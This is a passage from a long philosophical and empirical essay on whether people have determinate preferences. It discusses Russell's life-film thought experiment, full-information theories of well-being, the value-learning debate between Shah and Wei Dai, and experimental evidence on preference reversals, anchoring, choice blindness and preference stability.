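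### What a fully informed person would want

Moral philosophers debated a similar test decades before Russell's book. They wanted to define what is good for a person, which may differ from what she prefers, but they also had to specify whose reactions count and under what conditions.

On the simplest definition, something is good for Alice if she desires it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers came to replace this definition. A person may want a drug only because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so the definition has to refer to what she would want if she knew them. She also has to know about the alternatives, understand what she knows and reason properly about how to get what she wants. Even then, she may lack knowledge that comes only from experience. To choose between two films, in Shemmer's example, she needs to know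 how they would affect her as well as facts about them, and only someone who has watched them knows that effect. The resulting definition resembles Russell's test, since what is good for Alice is now what she would want after experiencing all the lives open to her.

Richard Brandt defended an early theory of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Such theories appeal partly because they connect a person's good to her own motives. Loeb (1995) asks in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* why she would take any interest in her own good if the two were unconnected.

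But a fully informed person may have very little in common with their uninformed self. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self would enjoy spending the afternoon on a difficult proof, but this hardly shows that doing so would be good for the labourer.

Peter Railton's 1986 theory avoids this problem by defining a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self then acts as an adviser. After seeing both films, she reports what she wants the eighteen-year-old Alice to want, not which life she herself would now like to lead. If the films have given her a taste for expensive wine, she can allow for Alice not enjoying it enough to justify the price.

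Shemmer points out that the adviser needs some standard for making these allowances. Suppose she wants a life of leisure for herself and a life of hard work for Alice. She may just want Alice to suffer. We could require her to be benevolent, but a benevolent adviser is one who tries to promote Alice's good, which is what Railton set out to define. Anyone who uses an adviser to find out what Alice prefers faces the same circularity, because if the adviser has to go by Alice's preferences, those preferences must already exist.

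In another of Shemmer's cases, the informed adviser converts to a religion. Her information permits the conversion but does not require it, so another adviser with the same information might have remained an unbeliever. The convert wants Alice to convert too, although this would be unreasonable from Alice's standpoint. Shemmer suggests that in such cases the adviser can justifiably want for Alice only what Alice could reasonably accept. This condition rules out the convert's advice, but it does not always leave a single option. One adviser might recommend the library and another the mine, and Alice could reasonably accept either.

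### Whether one viewer can take in both lives

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that there could be such an adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the problem by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice between ice cream flavours. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach keeps the tastes she had before. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, and a normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who appreciated both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no character of her own with which to prefer either.

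Rosati also doubts that people would care what the adviser wanted for them. In Norlin's comparison, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, attacked the same theories by asking how the adviser would get her experience. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, and it turns on two ways of living through many lives:

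- A serial judge lives one life after another and remembers them all. Her memories then affect how she experiences the later lives.
- An amnesiac judge forgets each life before starting the next. She experiences each one as it would really be, but she judges them at different times with different information, and her verdicts may conflict.

Sobel concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. He argues, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations these theories remove from the adviser play a fundamental part in "shaping our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

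The experimenter with the two films faced the same choice about Alice's memory, and Sobel's argument suggests that he cannot avoid it. But the choice may not always affect the answer. Gwern objects that Sobel requires a judge who never errs, a standard that no moral theory could meet. Norlin thinks a theory could set a lower standard, such as knowing everything a person is capable of knowing about her options. And some lives are easy to rank without an ideal adviser. One of Gwern's readers imagines two people who live for a single day, one of whom spends it with a good book while angry baboons beat up the other.

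Russell similarly expects a clear preference to emerge, in many cases, before the films have filled in every detail. An early preference settles the comparison only if the remaining details could not reverse it. Alice can reject the day with the baboons after a minute because nothing later in the film could make up for it. But if a good library life and a good mining life appeal to her almost equally, each new scene may change which one she prefers, so we could not reliably predict her final preference from the one she has halfway through.

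### Lives that change the person judging

Laurie Paul's worry about decision theory applies even to a viewer with a perfect memory. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that a new experience can teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and can also change what she most cares about. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (2022) gives tasting Vegemite as an example of a new experience that doesn't significantly change anyone. Becoming a parent usually does both. A childless woman cannot know what having her own child would be like, and she can't rely on what parents tell her, because parenthood may have given them the values by which they judge it.

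A sufficiently detailed film would show her what parenthood is like. It would not solve the problem that parenthood would change her values, and it might make that problem worse, since a convincing virtual experience of raising a child could give her a parent's values before she had made her decision.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, gives a numerical example of this kind of change. A man who loves art can go to art school, keep his values and become a struggling artist, or go to business school, acquire a banker's values and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scores the man's preferences over combinations of circumstances and values from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With his present preferences, the man gives 0.8 to life as a struggling artist and 0.3 to life as a successful banker. After becoming a banker, he would give the banker's life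 1.

If the artist's present preferences decide whether he should become a banker, he should stay an artist. Voorhoeve objects that this disregards the view he would take of his own life as a banker. If his future preferences decide it, he loses his say over what sort of person he becomes, and people care about having that say. Someone committed to art wants to go on appreciating it, and would not think it harmless to lose that appreciation even if he had fewer unsatisfied desires as a result.

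Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose we treat the artist's and the banker's numbers as comparable and count only the present and future selves. If the future banker gets 5/7 of the weight, the two lives are equally good, because becoming a banker scores 2/7 × 0.3 + 5/7 × 1 = 0.8, the same as staying an artist. The man should become a banker if the future self gets more weight than that, and stay an artist if it gets less. The method gives an answer for any set of weights, but the man still has to choose them.

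Russell asks for an answer based on who Alice is now, which in effect gives all the weight to her present self. But elsewhere in *Human Compatible* he writes that it is unclear whether to go by the preferences a person has when she decides or by those she will have afterwards. He mentions patients whose wishes about medical treatment change dramatically once they are seriously ill.

Even Alice's present self may give no clear instructions. She might be timid and wish she were brave. Rosati argues that full-information theories cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If he is right, Alice now wants both the comfort of the library and the courage she would gain in the mine. The films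 could show her exactly how much of each she would get, but not how much weight to give her wish to be brave against her wish to be comfortable.

### What a virtual experience leaves out

A virtual experience shows a life as the person living it would experience it. Suppose Alice has two possible lives as a miner that would feel exactly the same to her. In one, her husband loves her, and in the other he pretends to for forty years. The virtual experiences of these lives would be identical, so the test would count her as indifferent, but most people in her place would prefer the life in which their husband loves them.

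Robert Nozick made the general point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experiences.

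Later surveys partly support him. Dan Weijers found that 84 percent of the students he asked would refuse, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers 77 percent would refuse and 13 percent would accept. But people may refuse because they distrust the machine or dislike giving up the life they know. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a study that he published in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, and whether they would stay in it or return to reality. He described reality in three ways:

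| What reality is like | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Their real life is unlike the one they know, with no further details | 46% |
| They are multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

Many people seem to want to keep the life they have, whether it is inside the machine or outside. Few would stay in the machine if contact with reality mattered most to them, and it would be odd for half to turn down a millionaire's life in Monaco if only experience mattered. Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, with nearly all his best experiences inside. About 55 percent of respondents chose the machine for him.

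So a film from the inside would leave out something that matters to many people, though how much it matters depends on how the researcher asks. The experimenter could add a narrator to tell Alice whether her husband loves her, but would then have to decide which facts the narrator mentions, and a full list would go well beyond her life. Preferences in Russell's sense also cover events after a person's death. Alice might prefer the library life only if the library is still open fifty years after her funeral, which a film that ended at her death couldn't show.

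### Judging a life from memory

When Alice compares the two films, she will be comparing her memories of them. An experiment that Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues published in 1993 shows how memory can affect such a comparison. Thirty-two students each put a hand in painfully cold water twice, with a seven-minute gap. One trial lasted 60 seconds, at 14 degrees Celsius. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, during which the water slowly warmed to 15 degrees, which is still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and then asked the students which they would rather repeat. Twenty-two chose the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

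Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense and last moments, and take little notice of how long it lasted. Suppose a student's discomfort is 8 out of 10 during the first minute and falls steadily to 5 during the extra 30 seconds. Adding up the discomfort second by second gives 60 × 8 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 30 × 6.5 = 675 for the long one. Averaging the peak and the end gives 8 for the short trial and (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 for the long one, so the long trial seems less bad in memory.

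The students had a great advantage over Alice because they had been through both options, were choosing between 60 and 90 seconds rather than between two lifetimes, and answered within minutes. Their answers still depended on memory. If the researchers had shown them a second-by-second record of their discomfort, some would probably have chosen the short trial.

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi found something similar in 2001, when they asked people to judge whole lives. Participants read a short biography of a fictional woman, Jen, who died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident. In one version she had been extremely happy for all of her thirty years. In another she lived five years longer, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest. People rated the longer life as less desirable, and even thought it contained less happiness in total. The researchers called this the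 James Dean effect, after the film star who died at twenty-four. People also thought a miserable life was better if it had five more years at the end that were bad, but less bad than the rest. When other participants read that Jen lived to sixty instead of thirty, their ratings were almost the same.

These readers were judging someone else's life from a page of text, and a film might have given them a better sense of five extra years. Preferring a short life that ends at its height isn't obviously a mistake, but it does look like a mistake to believe that adding five pleasant years to a life reduces its total happiness.

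Russell reports that Kahneman was ambivalent, writing that the remembering self "simply made a mistake" about the cold water but also that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want. Russell, who doesn't think that people must prefer the highest sum of pleasure, adds that a memory can have effects of its own. The memory of an afternoon picking blackberries may keep someone going through years of drudgery. This is a good reason to respect Alice's verdict if she prefers a life with a few wonderful days. But she might give different answers when relying on memory and when looking at a record of every day, and the effects of memory don't settle which way to ask her.

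### Alice as she is now

Ambitious value learning means inferring from a person's behaviour a utility function that captures everything she cares about, so that a machine could serve her better than she could serve herself. In the 2018 post *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asks whether this is possible even in theory, assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data. The data include what the person would do if placed in any simulated environment and given false memories of her life so far.

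Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, objected in the comments that people with different life experiences end up with different values. If the simulation gives Alice a miner's memories, it reveals a miner's preferences, which may not fit into one utility function with those of Alice the librarian. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is today, so that she keeps her real memories and the false ones begin from the present. This is close to Russell's "who you are now". But Shah added that if different experiences do produce people with different values, there is no single true utility function for any method to find.

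The same person can still reach different views depending on which arguments she meets and in what order. Shah accepted as broadly correct that someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but not argument B may end up with different goals from someone who hears B but not A. Suppose the films include the books Alice reads, and two versions start with exactly the same Alice and contain no lies. In one, she reads early on that a good life is one of service to a community, and when she later comes across a defence of adventure, it strikes her as selfish. In the other, she reads the defence of adventure first, and the book about service then seems timid to her.

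In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. These effects were on single answers within one questionnaire, so they don't show that order could change a person's deepest commitments. Lukas Gloor, another commenter on Shah's post, hoped that it rarely could, and thought that what he now considered most important would usually survive as long as nobody was trying to manipulate him.

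To get around this problem, Dai proposed that the machine first find out how Alice wants to work out her values. She might want time to think, people to talk to and protection from pressure. It would then learn her utility function only from future lives that met those conditions. Shah pointed out that this relies on people not being mistaken about how they want their lives to go. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about that himself.

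Shah also argued that a utility function must exist, even though people contradict themselves. One could rank all the courses of action open to a person, pick the best and find a utility function under which it comes out best. Shah wrote that such a function exists as long as there is an ordering of the courses of action, an assumption he found very reasonable.

This doesn't show that a person has preferences among the options below the best one. Suppose Alice's best course of action is to run a city library, and she has no ranking of the other two, a village library and the mine. A function that gives the city library 1 and the others 0 makes the city library best. It is still best if the function gives the village library 0.9 and the mine 0, or the village library 0 and the mine 0.9. If the city library then closes, the second function ranks the village library first and the third ranks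 the mine first, and nothing about Alice favours either function. Shah could reply that his ordering covers every pair, but he can't assume this, because the dispute is about whether people have such an ordering. Gloor objected instead that ranking the courses of action would involve many difficult judgement calls, and he expected always to be nervous about getting them wrong by a standard he couldn't describe. Shah thought that in principle there is a best way of making those calls.

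In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what she would care about after some ideal process of learning and reflection. He doubts that any single process is the right one. There are many, and they may produce different selves who disagree. One could choose a process based on the person's present attitudes, but those may be unclear or inconsistent, or may themselves change on reflection. Carlsmith also considers whether the processes might converge, and whether to accept that some questions have no answer if they don't. He still thinks it is useful to imagine idealized selves, because they may notice things she has missed. But he thinks she may at some point have to decide what to care about rather than wait to discover it.

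The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, gives an argument that shows why the choice of process is so awkward. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on the watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check, since any reading would be right. Likewise, if Alice already has a preference, good films and a calm mood make her answer more likely to be correct. But if her answer to the test creates her preference, we need some other reason for using good films rather than bad ones.

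One possible reason is that Alice herself doesn't want to choose based on false information, a bad mood or a misleading edit. That rules out many versions of the test, but it doesn't determine which film the experimenter should show first.

### Where the different versions agree

This suggests a position between Russell's confidence and complete scepticism. A preference is determinate when every reasonable version of the test gives the same answer. If Alice would choose the library life whichever film came first, however the editor compressed the films and whenever the experimenter asked, it is a fact about her, as she is now, that she prefers that life. If the two lives come out exactly equal for her in every version, she is indifferent. If reasonable versions give different answers, there is no fact about which life she prefers.

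One of Gwern's readers defended a similar view of well-being in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, he wrote, it is reasonable to conclude that the two lives are incomparable for her. He did not think this counted against the theory. Just as a definition of baldness should not make a single hair the difference between being bald and not, a theory of what is good for someone need not rank every pair of lives.

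Suppose the experimenter can edit the films in two ways, show them in two orders and ask Alice to choose at two different moments, which makes eight versions. If in all eight she chooses an absorbing library life over a life in which the mine closes, the result does not depend on his decisions. Now suppose the mine stays open, and she chooses the library in five versions and the mine in three. This majority does not show that she prefers the library, because the experimenter could get a different count by adding a third way of editing, without any change in Alice.

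The moderate position depends heavily on which versions of the test count as "reasonable". If we accept too many, including films that hypnotize the viewer, hardly any preference will be determinate. If we accept only one, every preference will be determinate, but only because we chose that version. We can easily exclude films that contain false information or work like a drug. It is harder to say whether Alice should feel the miner's pride as her own, or whether the films should include the argument about service. The experimenter should take into account any views she has about this, but those views may be as unsettled as her preference between the two careers.

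## Whether preferences exist before people are asked

Psychologists can ask people for the same preference in different ways and check whether their answers change. They can't show Alice eight versions of two films about her future, but they can run a similar test with bets, bottles of wine and photographs. The answers often do change, and many psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences. That is, people form a preference in answering a question, so the way somebody asks can shape it.

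Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, contrast this view with the traditional assumption in economics that preferences already exist. They report that most researchers fall in between, thinking that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of choice.

### Bets that people rank in two ways

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a small prize, and the other a poor chance of a large one. Here is a typical pair, which economists used in a later experiment:

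| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot. Later, when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $3.80 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. She has put a higher price on the bet she rejected. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, a trader could sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3.80. She would have lost $1.20 and would own neither bet.

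Of the 173 students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer. Carelessness would produce both kinds about equally often, so it can't explain the result. The two psychologists later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

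The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had caused the reversals, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they tried to eliminate them. They let some students play for real money and used a procedure that rewards honest prices. The seller names her lowest price, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet at the offered price. Otherwise, she plays it. A seller who values a bet at $3.85 but asks $5 must keep it if the offer is $4.50, so exaggerating can only hurt her.

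Playing for real money clearly didn't eliminate the reversals. Students who played for real money reversed 70 percent of their choices of the safe bet, compared with 56 percent for students who received a flat fee. Some economists doubt that this measure shows that money made the reversals more common.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause in 1990 by adding a sum of cash to the choices. In the example, the sum could be $4.40, which is between the woman's two prices. If she would rather have $4.40 than the long shot, her price of $5 was too high by the standard of her own choices. If she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4.40, and $4.40 to the safe bet, her choices are circular. Only about 10 percent of the reversals were circular. About two thirds occurred because people had overpriced the long shot, probably as a result of a question about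 dollars drawing their attention to the $16 prize.

People's choices were mostly consistent with one another, which gives some support to the view that preferences are settled. Someone who holds that view could treat the prices as mistakes. But people who name a price are also saying what a bet is worth to them, and the experiment doesn't show that the woman's choices, rather than her prices, express her real preference.

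### Prices that are orderly but arbitrary

An irrelevant number can also change what people will pay. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy it. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

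Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors explain this by supposing that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Suppose she would pay something between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the highly rated one, and her digits are 25. Her ranges don't determine whether she accepts the ordinary wine at $25. If she happens to say yes, she will also accept the highly rated wine at $25, and she will later price both at $25 or more, with the highly rated wine higher.

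The students might have been unsure how good the products were. To rule this out, the researchers had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise before pricing it. They then asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents and asked the others about 50 cents. Psychologists call these amounts anchors. Next, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Averaged over the three lengths, people with the 10-cent anchor asked for 40 cents and people with the 50-cent anchor asked for 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

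In a version with longer noises and larger payments, the order in which students priced the noises also mattered. Those who priced ten minutes first asked for $5.16 on average, while those who started with 100 seconds and worked up to ten minutes asked for $7.15. Students in each group seem to have picked a rough price for the first noise and then adjusted it sensibly for longer or shorter ones.

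An observer who saw only a student's later prices would find a neat relationship between price and duration, and might infer that the student had a stable dislike of noise. But a person whose first answer was arbitrary can still satisfy the axioms of revealed preference by remembering her earlier answers and trying to be consistent with them. So the consistency that economists usually take as evidence of an underlying preference may only show that people remember their earlier answers.

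But the anchors had no detectable effect on how the students ranked eleven annoyances at the end of the version with longer noises. On average, they placed five minutes of the noise between missing a bus by a few seconds and finding that they had bought spoiled milk. They may have known quite well how annoying the noise was but had no settled way of turning annoyance into dollars.

In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one of their experiments, which Ariely describes in *Predictably Irrational* (2008), he asked some of his students whether they would pay $10 to hear him read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $10. The first group then offered about $1 for a short reading, $2 for a medium one and just over $3 for a long one.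 The second group demanded about $1.30, $2.70 and $4.80 for listening to the same readings. Both groups thought a longer reading should involve more money, but they disagreed about whether Ariely or the students should pay.

### Whether the anchoring results hold up

Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and reported in 2014 that the high anchor raised prices by about 29 percent, roughly half the original effect and small enough that chance could easily have produced it. They also warned against trusting a single surprising result. Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 100 are true, and their experiments detect 80 percent of the true ideas and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false ones. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so a positive result has only a 64 percent chance of being right. If a second, independent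 experiment is also positive, the chance rises to about 97 percent.

Maniadis and his colleagues considered their experiment a failed replication. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) disagree in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada. The two anchors moved average prices apart by 0.94 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.26 in the repetition, but the repetition's margin of error ran from no effect to 0.64, which would be a sizable effect. Nearly half the prices in the repetition were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. Rounding could also hide an effect. If an anchor doubled someone's price from 3 to 6 cents and she rounded both to 5, the effect would be invisible.

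Independent replications matter more than usual here because in 2021 the same bloggers published evidence that someone had fabricated data in an unrelated paper that Ariely co-wrote. The journal retracted the paper, and Ariely denied fabricating anything.

Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment with his students every year and reports that it works. Because previous results had been inconsistent, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) combined earlier data on what people will pay with new experiments. It concluded that the anchoring effect was generally robust. But when economists asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for a plainly random price, they found no effect on the prices these people later demanded.

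The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 measurements of anchoring across many kinds of judgment. On average, high and low anchors moved people's answers apart by 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after a correction for unpublished failures. But it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake, and both were true of the social security experiment. Anchoring is therefore well established, but it is much less certain that a random number can triple what people will really pay for a keyboard. If random numbers usually move prices only a little, people's ranges of acceptable prices are narrower than the original results suggest.

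### Defending a choice one did not make

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues tested whether people notice when they receive something they did not choose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researcher then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

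People noticed about 13 percent of these switches at once. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to only 26 percent. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness, and in 2010 they reported it among supermarket shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas.

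This also happens with political views. Before the 2010 Swedish election, the researchers asked voters about issues that divided the two main coalitions and secretly altered some of the answers on their forms. People corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers. When the researchers added up the answers on each form, 92 percent of voters accepted a total that put them closer to the other side than they really were. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, false feedback of this kind changed people's political attitudes, and some of the change remained a week later.

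These results are strong evidence that people can give fluent reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, but weaker evidence that they had no preference to begin with. A man may have found one face more attractive for the few seconds he looked at it, forgotten which it was, and trusted the photograph in his hand. If the two faces appealed to him almost equally, he had little reason to remember which one he chose. The lasting changes in attitude are more of a problem for Russell, because they suggest that explaining a preference can help create it. If the career counsellor misremembers Alice's answer and asks her why she chose the mine, she may come to prefer it.

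### Whether practice reveals a stable ranking

Plott came to think that the experimental results reflected the subjects' inexperience. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, according to which people have stable preferences but at first don't know how to act on them in an unfamiliar task. Their early choices are impulsive and short-sighted. With practice, feedback and a good reason to care about the result, they start to choose according to the preferences they already had.

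Reversals become less common with practice. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both inside and outside markets. Collins and James (2015) note that this work reduced reversals, which the changes Grether and Plott made in 1979 had not. The usual one-sided pattern largely disappeared in auctions repeated five times. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people who reversed their preferences, much as in the example of the trader, and reversals became rare once people had lost money a few times.

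List found a similar effect of experience at a sports card show. He gave each visitor one of two collectible items of about equal value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have accepted, since about half would have received the item they liked less. Roughly 45 percent of professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, presumably because the visitors had become attached to the item they had been given.

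Experience seems to matter in the labour market too. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, asked people what wage they would demand for a task. Those with less education and less work experience were more influenced by an anchor. This doesn't show that experience caused the difference, but it suggests that an eighteen-year-old choosing a career may be more easily influenced too.

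Practice could also make people consistent without revealing preferences they already had, because they may copy one another. Ariely and colleagues held auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid for payment to hear the unpleasant noise. Everyone wrote down the payment they would accept, the three lowest bidders heard the noise, and each received the fourth-lowest bid. If the students had been discovering how much they disliked the noise, groups with 10-cent and $1 anchors should have moved towards the same price. Instead, bids converged within each group, but students with the low anchor still bid an average of 67 cents for a minute of noise, compared with $2.11 for those with the high anchor.

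Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden likewise found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the last price they had seen, an effect they called shaping. In a later study by Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer, market experience removed the familiar preference reversals and produced new ones in the opposite direction. Neither result fits well with the idea that people have a hidden ranking that experience gradually reveals.

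Losing money to a trader teaches people something, but perhaps only to avoid contradictions. The woman with the two bets could become consistent by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing it over the other bet. Her loss of $1.20 is a reason to make one of these changes, but not a reason to prefer one to the other.

Plott's hypothesis is in any case hard to apply to careers. A dealer makes thousands of trades and quickly learns how each one turned out. Alice will probably choose a first career only once. After twenty years in a library, she will know a lot about working there but almost nothing about how she would have liked the mine.

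### Whether large aims are more stable

Another reply is that construction affects small or unfamiliar choices but not people's large aims. People have little reason to decide on an exact price for thirty seconds of noise before they are asked. Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer behaviour, argued in 2008 that researchers exaggerate construction because they design experiments to shift people's answers and seldom look for stable preferences. He thought that some preferences lie dormant until a person encounters the thing, as a liking for durian might.

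The best evidence for this reply comes from research on vocational interests, such as interest in practical, artistic or scientific work. In 2005 Douglas Low and colleagues reviewed 66 studies that had measured people's vocational interests more than once. These interests became much more stable between the ages of eighteen and twenty-two, and stayed about equally stable for the next two decades. They were also more stable than personality traits. So Alice may already have lasting interests that favour one career, although she is at an age when such interests are still settling.

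This kind of stability concerns how people compare with one another. If Alice at twenty likes working with her hands more than most people do, she probably still will at forty. But her ranking of particular jobs could change greatly, and we can infer little about how she would weigh an interest against her salary or her friends.

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. They asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. Some people hardly ever changed their answers, while others often did. Changes were more common when people took longer to answer or found the case difficult.

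People answering at random would have changed their answers far more often, so most participants had fairly firm leanings, even about strangers and difficult cases. But anyone using these answers to guide a hospital would misjudge some people's views if they asked only once. A participant could change an answer because they were tired and clicked the wrong patient, or because the case really was evenly balanced for them. Participants changed their answers more often in difficult cases, which fits the second explanation better, though difficult questions also cause more mistakes.

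Stability doesn't prove that a preference existed before the first question. People may repeat an answer because they remember it, or because they construct it again each time from the same lasting concerns, such as saving the younger patient. The case of the Swedish voters also suggests that some large aims may be constructed. Taxes and wiretapping are important subjects that most of the voters had probably thought about before, yet they defended answers they had not given. Having thought about a particular question and acted on it seems to protect a preference more than the importance of the subject does.

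### The inner rational agent

Economists who accept these findings have to decide what to do when someone's choices conflict. Many assume that the person has a true preference and that the conflict comes from error. They then try to work out what the person would choose with full information, full attention and complete self-control.

Ridout (2021), in *Choosing for the Right Reasons*, shows how ingenious this can be. Consider a man who has to choose where to watch a film:

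- Offered film A alone or film B alone, he picks A.
- Offered film B alone or film A beside a disabled stranger, he picks B.
- Offered film A alone or film A beside the stranger, he sits beside the stranger.

His choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them. Ridout explains them by supposing that he wants to avoid the stranger but acts on this wish only when he can excuse it as a taste in films. In her model, a person has one real preference and a set of preferences that he considers acceptable to act on. He picks what he most wants from the options that rank first under at least one acceptable preference.

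Different real preferences can still fit the same choices. Ridout gets a unique answer by assuming that choices reflect the person's real preference unless there is evidence that they don't. This gives a convincing result for the man in the cinema. But the model assumes that he has a complete and consistent ranking, so its result is no evidence that he has one. In the experiment the example comes from, different people made the different choices, and Ridout notes that a mixture of people with ordinary preferences could have produced the same results.

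Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that the whole approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Economists call removing the shell's effects "purification". But psychologists explain choices by attention, memory, emotion and habit, without referring to an inner agent who already has consistent preferences. If we removed those processes, nothing might be left that could choose.

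Their example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but never lacks information, attention or self-control. SuperReasoner may still want cake more when he sees it first, without making a mistake in logic or believing anything false. Better reasoning alone therefore doesn't show that he has one true preference regardless of the display, and an economist who says he must have one needs a further argument.

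A similar problem arises even when somebody willingly corrects himself. Savage, whose axioms appeared earlier, described his own answers to a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. He chose a certain $500,000 over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also chose a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 over an 11 percent chance of $500,000. No utility function fits both choices. Savage then redescribed each gamble as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

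| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First gamble | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 11 percent chance of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

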